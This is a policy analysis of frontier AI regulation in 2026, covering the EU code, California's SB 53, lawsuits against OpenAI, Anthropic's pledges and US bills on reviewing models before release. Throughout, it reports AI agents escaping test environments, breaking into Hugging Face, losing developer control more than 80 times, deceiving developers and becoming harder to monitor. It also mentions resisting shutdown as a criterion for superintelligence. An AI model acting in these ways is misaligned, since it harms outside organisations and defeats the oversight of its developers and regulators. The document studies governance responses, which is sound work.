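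The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025, updated since) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU AI Act. Two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

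### Who approved the code

The European Parliament and EU ministers passed the AI Act, but neither voted on the code. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office and the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, to assess whether the code covers the Act's duties and publish their conclusion.

IAPP reported that when the drafters delivered the final text, it was still unclear whether the Commission and the member states would endorse it. The Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the AI Board also found the code adequate. The Commission's opinion came 22 days after the drafters finished and one day before the Act's duties took effect. Rejecting the code would have left companies with new legal duties and no agreed way to meet them, so the reviewers were under some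 pressure to accept it. Digital Policy Alert notes that the code can still be monitored and adapted.

Article 56 of the AI Act also lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU (European Union, 2024). A committee of member-state representatives would first vote on the draft, and a large enough majority against it would block approval. The Commission does not appear to have used this power, as it mentions only the finding of adequacy on its page about the code.

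The benefit of general validity is unclear. It would give the code a firmer legal status and give governments a vote that could block it, but it probably wouldn't force Meta to follow the code, because the Act lets a company prove in other ways that it meets its duties.

Even then, Parliament would have only a small role. It could tell the Commission that a draft implementing act went beyond the powers in the AI Act, and the Commission would have to reconsider the draft but could then proceed with it. While the experts were drafting the code, members of Parliament could only comment. In March 2025, several members who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights. The final code requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological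 and nuclear weapons. It gives companies more discretion over other risks.

This arrangement is defensible because Parliament voted on the duties themselves, and experts can revise a technical code faster than legislators can amend a statute. But Parliament did not vote on the finished code, which is the same weakness Hathaway found in American laws that authorise agreements in advance.

### What signing changes for a company

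Every provider must obey the AI Act, whether or not it signs the code. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises for them. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties that chapter covers. xAI opted out of the copyright and transparency chapters, so it must find another way to show that it meets those rules.

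Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act. It must, however, take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. The code also gives officials specific commitments to check. If a company promised to commission outside tests and didn't, the AI Office can start from that fact instead of arguing about what "systemic risk" requires.

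Signatories also meet in a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. Campaign groups are not members. The meetings should make enforcement more consistent, but they also give the companies regular contact with their regulator while it decides what the code's vaguer phrases mean.

### The AI Office's first enforcement work

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 the Commission was still negotiating with OpenAI over access for EU officials, and that cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult.

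Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

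The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model. The British AI Security Institute has no such power, and the White House accord doesn't create one. But a company doesn't need the AI Office's agreement before it releases a model, so an order could come too late to recall published weights.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and online tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which help the AI Office decide when to act. A company's own engineers can therefore report concerns to a regulator that has the power to follow up.

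The AI Office's first formal step was to send letters requesting information. It asked some developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the letters to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, although Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

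On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company cannot report an escape it hasn't noticed, whatever the reporting deadline, so the Commission's questions about monitoring may matter more than its questions about past incidents.

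It also wants information on how the companies have changed their safety practices and on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

In December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not publicly fined a developer of general-purpose models or ordered one to withdraw a model.

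Any case will probably depend on whether the Act applies to a model that the company hasn't released. Some lawyers say it covers only models on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading suits the Commission, and a court may not accept it. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If both arguments fail, the EU's strongest powers will not apply to the kind of incident that worried people most in 2026.

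### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*; California Legislature, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It took effect in January 2026.

The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

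The version of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. But the company has to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. The bill sets no minimum standard, so a company could probably satisfy the section on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them. No official approves the framework.

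Once the framework exists, the law gives outsiders several ways to check it:

- **Changes.** The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- **New models.** By the time it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
- **Internal use.** It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
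- **Honesty.** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.
- **Staff.** It must not punish employees responsible for handling these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general.

Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the framework and publication rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is 0.005 percent of revenue, while the EU's would be 3 percent, or $600 million. An official finding that the company broke its commitments might hurt it more than the fine.

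Under the EU code, a specialist office sees the unredacted framework, but the public may see only a summary. California's SB 53 lets everyone read the framework, apart from redactions that the company must explain, but no state office has a duty to judge its quality.

### A disputed promise about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them all in place.

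OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows a difficulty with enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. A vague promise is harder to break, so a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to write vaguely. The watchdog could not sue to enforce the framework. The attorney general could have asked a court to interpret it, but no public case followed.

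### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A senior Office of Emergency Services official told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The reason is how the law defines incidents. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the bill analysis, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

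The EU did better here, as OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before their incidents became public, officials told Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this disclosure with doubts about whether US state laws could handle similar events. The companies cooperated, but it is unclear whether EU law required them to report, given the argument over models in testing.

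In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the gap directly, and it would also require OpenAI's rivals to do a kind of monitoring that OpenAI now had to build anyway.

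### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without SB 53. In September he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry, which the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

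California's two claims against OpenAI rest on older law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and created a public nuisance. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

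During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. These incidents were not necessarily all attacks on outsiders. A subpoena and the prospect of a lawsuit seem to have drawn more information from OpenAI than letters from members of Congress did.

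California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, so the extent of the problem remains unclear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That last point has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, but it better supports suing more companies or passing a general rule than not suing OpenAI.

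The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost a defendant $200,000, though the court might also count misleading statements separately, which would make the total much larger. A court order would matter more because it could require particular safeguards. That would let a judge decide what was adequate, which SB 53 doesn't authorize any official to do. No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them, and a contested case could take years.

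Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sought a stricter measure, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would face outside oversight that neither state's legislature had required of it.

### New York, Illinois and California's auditor laws

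New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they must report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than SB 53's 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The new office may be the most useful part. A permanent staff can compare companies' frameworks and notice when a company drops a promise, which an attorney general with thousands of other cases may not do. But the office cannot refuse permission for a model. An earlier version of the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that ban when they brought the law closer to California's.

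Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, starting in 2028. Steptoe notes that California legislators left third-party audits out of SB 53, though earlier proposals had included them. An audit can show whether a company follows its framework without waiting for a whistleblower or an accident, but like the White House accord's audits, it may test the company only against its own standards.

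In September 2026, California adopted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, both introduced as bills in 2025. As first drafted, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, which would then get some protection from lawsuits. Rules on auditors' independence would fill a gap in the accord. Legal protection in return for a certificate is riskier, because it gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

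### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

A new version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also added public safety plans and regular risk reports.

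Anthropic justified the change by arguing that it would achieve little by stopping while less careful developers carried on. This is a serious argument, but the old promise was valuable mainly because it applied when pausing would hurt the company, and companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety when competition is close.

Outsiders had little say:

| Question | EU code | California's SB 53 |
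|---|---|---|
| Whom did Anthropic have to tell? | The AI Office, within five working days, if the policy was part of its framework under the code | The public, within 30 days and with reasons, if the policy was part of its framework under SB 53 |
| Who could object? | The AI Office, but without enforcement powers until August | Anyone, but without legal effect |
| Who could have stopped the change? | Nobody | Nobody |

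In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53's duty to justify changes may therefore not have applied to the pledge in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic published and explained the new version anyway. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers the voluntary policy, so the company could not safely claim to follow a promise it had abandoned.

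If the pledge had been in the California framework, Anthropic could still have legally removed it, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general could have sued only if Anthropic had broken the pledge while it was still in force. SB 53 doesn't require notice before a change takes effect, so a company could weaken its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

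Dropping the pledge had limited effect under the EU code, because Anthropic had separately promised, by signing the code, to go ahead with a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. Anthropic's position relative to competitors doesn't affect how safe its model is, so it would have trouble using a rival's progress to justify a risk it had already called unacceptable. But it could revise what it considered acceptable. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand the company's reasoning, evaluate the model and, if it finds a serious risk, require stronger safeguards. The Office has no power to restore a promise simply because the company deleted it, so it would have to argue that the model is dangerous.

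Anthropic can still pause after the change, as its six-week delay in November 2026 showed. But the company chose that delay, and going ahead would not have broken its earlier pledge, which it had withdrawn nine months before.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, warned that many developers were quietly walking back their commitments, KQED reported.

A law could require a regulator's consent before a company weakens its framework. That would probably make companies promise less initially, especially in areas where nobody yet knows what limit is sensible. Requiring notice, say 60 days before a weaker promise takes effect, would burden them much less. Employees, customers and regulators could object before the company released a model under the new terms. For the most serious risks, a minimum standard in law would be better still, because a company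 could not remove it by editing its own document.

### Objections from companies and safety advocates

Companies disagree about how much of this regulation they want. When SB 53 passed, Anthropic praised it, while OpenAI and Meta saw some merit in it without endorsing it, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected. A common industry complaint is that developers will face different rules in every state. This is less of a problem for published frameworks, since one document can satisfy several states, than for incident reports, which have different definitions and deadlines.

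OpenAI's position has been the least clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that helped draft SB 53, accused the company of trying to "gut" the bill by exempting developers that worked with the federal government on evaluations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that the company had not opposed the bill, only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Less than a year later, OpenAI asked for a stronger version.

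The larger threat to these laws comes from Washington. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override it, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology rules to target American companies, so a large EU fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could lead to a trade dispute.

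Safety advocates mostly complain that the rules rely on what companies say about themselves. In November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in writing to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

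The second request is more urgent. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate a model, but it needs qualified staff and computers to do so. Without them, it would have to judge a company's framework largely from evidence the company chose to collect.

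## Approval before a company acts: OpenAI's restructuring and bills on model release

OpenAI can release a new model in the United States without any official's permission. In 2025, however, it could not change its corporate form without legal risk unless two state attorneys general chose not to oppose it, and they used this leverage to bargain over safety before the change took effect. Members of Congress have since proposed giving officials a similar say over model releases.

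### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business.

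A nonprofit's directors must use its assets for its mission, but the people it exists to help usually cannot sue if the directors fail to do so. In Delaware, the attorney general represents these beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review of the recapitalization plan on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine it.

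California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable trusts and protects charities' assets in the state, even when a charity is incorporated elsewhere. His memorandum of understanding with OpenAI sets out this authority (California Attorney General, 2025).

Jennings published a "Statement of No Objection" and Bonta's office agreed not to object, but neither official issued a licence. OpenAI could perhaps have restructured without their agreement, but a lawsuit might have delayed the deal for years. SoftBank, a major investor, could also cut its planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Delay therefore hurt the company more than the reviewers, which is unusual in AI oversight.

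In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would still control the for-profit business, which would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Jennings says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and OpenAI also mentioned its talks with both offices. But former employees, charities and Elon Musk had also fought the original plan, so the attorneys general probably deserve only part of the credit.

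Some critics wanted the two attorneys general to refuse the revised plan as well. The campaign group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever its formal structure. Both officials let the restructuring proceed in late October 2025.

### The safety conditions

The main commitments they obtained were:

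- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
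- Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.

For frontier AI, the committee's most important power is to refuse a model that has passed the company's own tests. The California agreement also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, and OpenAI must send Bonta a copy.

However, the committee already had these powers. The agreement traces them to a September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board and describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice. The attorneys general therefore preserved an internal check that investors might have wanted to weaken.

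### Enforcing the conditions

The California agreement is much firmer than the White House accord. Neither side can end it alone, and a state court in San Francisco settles disputes.

OpenAI must also give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change of control, a change to the company's mission, the loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors and a move of either headquarters out of California. His office can hire experts to examine such a change and charge the nonprofit for the reasonable cost.

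A notice from OpenAI that leaves out required information does not count as filed and does not start the 21 days. Congress had no comparable rule in 2015, when the House and the Obama administration disagreed about whether the Iran submission was complete.

If Bonta objected to a proposed change, he would have to persuade a judge to stop it, since the 21 days' notice gives him no veto. The agreement also sets no fixed penalty for a breach. But the notice gives him enough time to ask for an emergency order before the change happens, which is far better than learning of it afterward.

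Jennings also secured advance notice of significant governance changes. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes her saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom" on the public's behalf.

One weakness is that Bonta relied solely on what OpenAI and its advisers told him. He promised not to object on the condition that they had left out no material facts. If he discovered an omission now, he could argue that the promise no longer held, but the restructuring would be very hard to reverse once investors had bought shares in the new company.

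### What the agreement left to OpenAI

Under these conditions, the attorneys general cannot test a model, and OpenAI does not need their approval to release one. The 21-day notice does not cover changes to the company's safety framework. OpenAI must tell Bonta in advance about material changes to the safety committee's authority, but the agreement does not specify how far in advance.

The nonprofit's independence is also limited. Two of its directors must stay off the company's board, but the others may sit on both boards and would then in effect supervise themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

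In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A committee that stopped a valuable release could face similar pressure, despite its clear legal authority.

Not For Private Gain argues that how OpenAI implements the new structure may matter more than the legal outcome, and it published five indicators to watch over the following year. One useful test would be whether the safety committee or OpenAI's executives decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The agreement requires OpenAI to report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, but not to publish the committee's decisions.

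Bonta's office is also entitled to meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The office apparently did not learn from these meetings how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents in tests. According to the state's complaint, the company disclosed the total, more than 80, during Bonta's investigation. The agreement does not affect the parties' rights in other litigation, so Bonta was free to bring his November 2026 lawsuit.

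### The voluntary review ordered in June 2026

The Trump administration set up a review of models before release on 2 June 2026, but made it optional. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, federal agencies had 60 days to design the process with developers. It has three stages:

1. A developer asks whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, decides this after consulting other officials.
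2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as organisations that protect critical infrastructure.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The timing is sensible, since officials would see a model before even a limited release. But the test measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not necessarily detect a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Because the test uses classified benchmarks, outsiders cannot check whether they are any good.

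A company can release its model even if officials object, miss the 30-day deadline or never see the model. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

The process could still influence companies that want government contracts or good relations with Washington. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture". If Congress later made review compulsory, the NSA would already have a threshold and people trained to apply it. But a future president could abandon the process without asking Congress.

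### Bills that would require review

The idea of compulsory federal review predates Trump's order. A 2024 Senate bill recorded testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme national security risks from frontier models. Two later bills would address this possible gap in different ways.

| | June 2026 order | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
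| Who reviews | The NSA and other agencies | The Department of Energy | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| How long | Up to 30 days | No fixed period | Until the department decides |
| What they test | Cyber capabilities | The likelihood of loss of control, use as a weapon and other serious harm | Compliance with safety rules the department would write |
| If the reviewer does nothing | The company can release | The company can release if it has cooperated | The company cannot release |
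| If the result is bad | The company can release | The company can release if it has cooperated | The company cannot release |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

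The bill would ban deployment if a company refused to cooperate, but it wouldn't ban a model for failing its tests. The government would therefore get evidence about a model without having the final decision on its release. The department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is a cautious start because officials would learn how to test models before being asked to license them. But if they found a serious danger, they might have to rely on other laws or on persuasion to stop the release.

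Another Senate proposal would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the accord with AI companies. The proposal would have given testers two more weeks than the June order does, but the extra time would be much more valuable if they could also delay a release when they found a problem.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would halt training above a set threshold of computing power until a new department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems.

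The pause would therefore continue for as long as the president delayed appointing the department's leaders or Congress refused to fund it. An administration that opposed AI could prolong the pause without ever explaining why, though one that wanted AI development to resume would have a strong reason to set up the department quickly.

The bill would also ban "superintelligence" permanently. Crowell & Moring list some of the criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Some existing models arguably meet the first two. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Whether the ban would cover these models depends on how many criteria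 a system must meet, and how well.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Powers to stop a model

Other proposals would let companies proceed unless an official intervened. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Such an order could limit the damage but would come after the first harm.

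Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a stricter bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then builds even better AI. Crowell & Moring report that the bill would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. These penalties might lead employees to refuse unlawful instructions, but might also make them reluctant to report their own mistakes.

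In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico had obtained. Under the draft, a judge in Washington could block a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies".

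Those figures closely match California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which the Hugging Face attack did not meet, so a judge applying Anthropic's test would probably have had no grounds to stop the agents involved. A high threshold protects companies from officials who overreact, but the government would need strong evidence of a disaster before it could delay a model by even a few weeks.

### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

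On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed new laws. Some headlines reported these steps as a single pause.

First, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model, the early stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sold, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said it could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

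Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, a step that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes from the training delay. According to Freedom Bunker, new releases would wait until the company was better at detecting misuse.

The company also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model could help with research on future models. Safety research was exempt.

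Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were due to follow.

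No outside body had the power to require the delay or to make Anthropic extend it. In Britain, the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether ministers had discussed the delay or the proposed halt powers with their American counterparts. The reply recorded by UK Parliament mentioned regular contact with the United States on AI but did not answer either question directly.

The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after it listed on the stock market. They gained more than 10 percent that day but were also recovering from a fall the week before, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. One day's trading does not show that markets will reward a long pause, especially if a competitor uses the time to overtake the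 company that paused.

### Amodei's case for a legal power to halt development

Amodei had already called in June for the testing in Trump's order to be made mandatory and extended to biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay that month came with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models.

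His November essay outlined five rules for a federal law:

- Developers would assess risks before training or using an advanced model internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test models, and the government could block those that failed.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to that of employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
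- If a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards, the government could block its training or use.

The last rule appears much stricter than the October draft because officials would not have to show that a disaster was imminent. But Amodei called his proposals "an early outline", and the limits would determine how often the government could act. If officials set the limits far above current models, the rule might have no effect for years.

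InfoCom reports two other features that would protect outside oversight. States could pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and people harmed by a model could still sue its developer even if the developer had obtained approval and followed the law.

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", The Business Times reports. Agreement between two leading developers may help a bill pass Congress, but it also makes some people suspicious of the companies' motives.

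Dave Karpf (2026) raised this problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after Amodei's first essay on slowing development in September. He agreed that competition encourages companies to take risks, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the public should trust the industry to regulate itself. A slower race could benefit the leader, so legislators should ask independent experts to help choose the limits and waiting periods.

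Others find the proposals too weak. Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control should be banned, and AI safety experts warned that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful management can make the risks acceptable.

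Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. If companies cannot build it safely, a 90-day wait would mostly postpone the danger.

### Queues and delay

The best-known opponent of pre-approval is David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In August 2026 he called one proposal for federal oversight "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China moved ahead, and that developers would capture the regulator, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) take years to approve new products.

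His comparison with drugs is partly misleading. The FDA aims to decide on most new drug applications within about ten months of accepting them, and on priority applications within six. Companies spend much of the remaining time running trials to produce the evidence. Frontier developers already test their models before release, so a regulator could review much of that testing as it happens.

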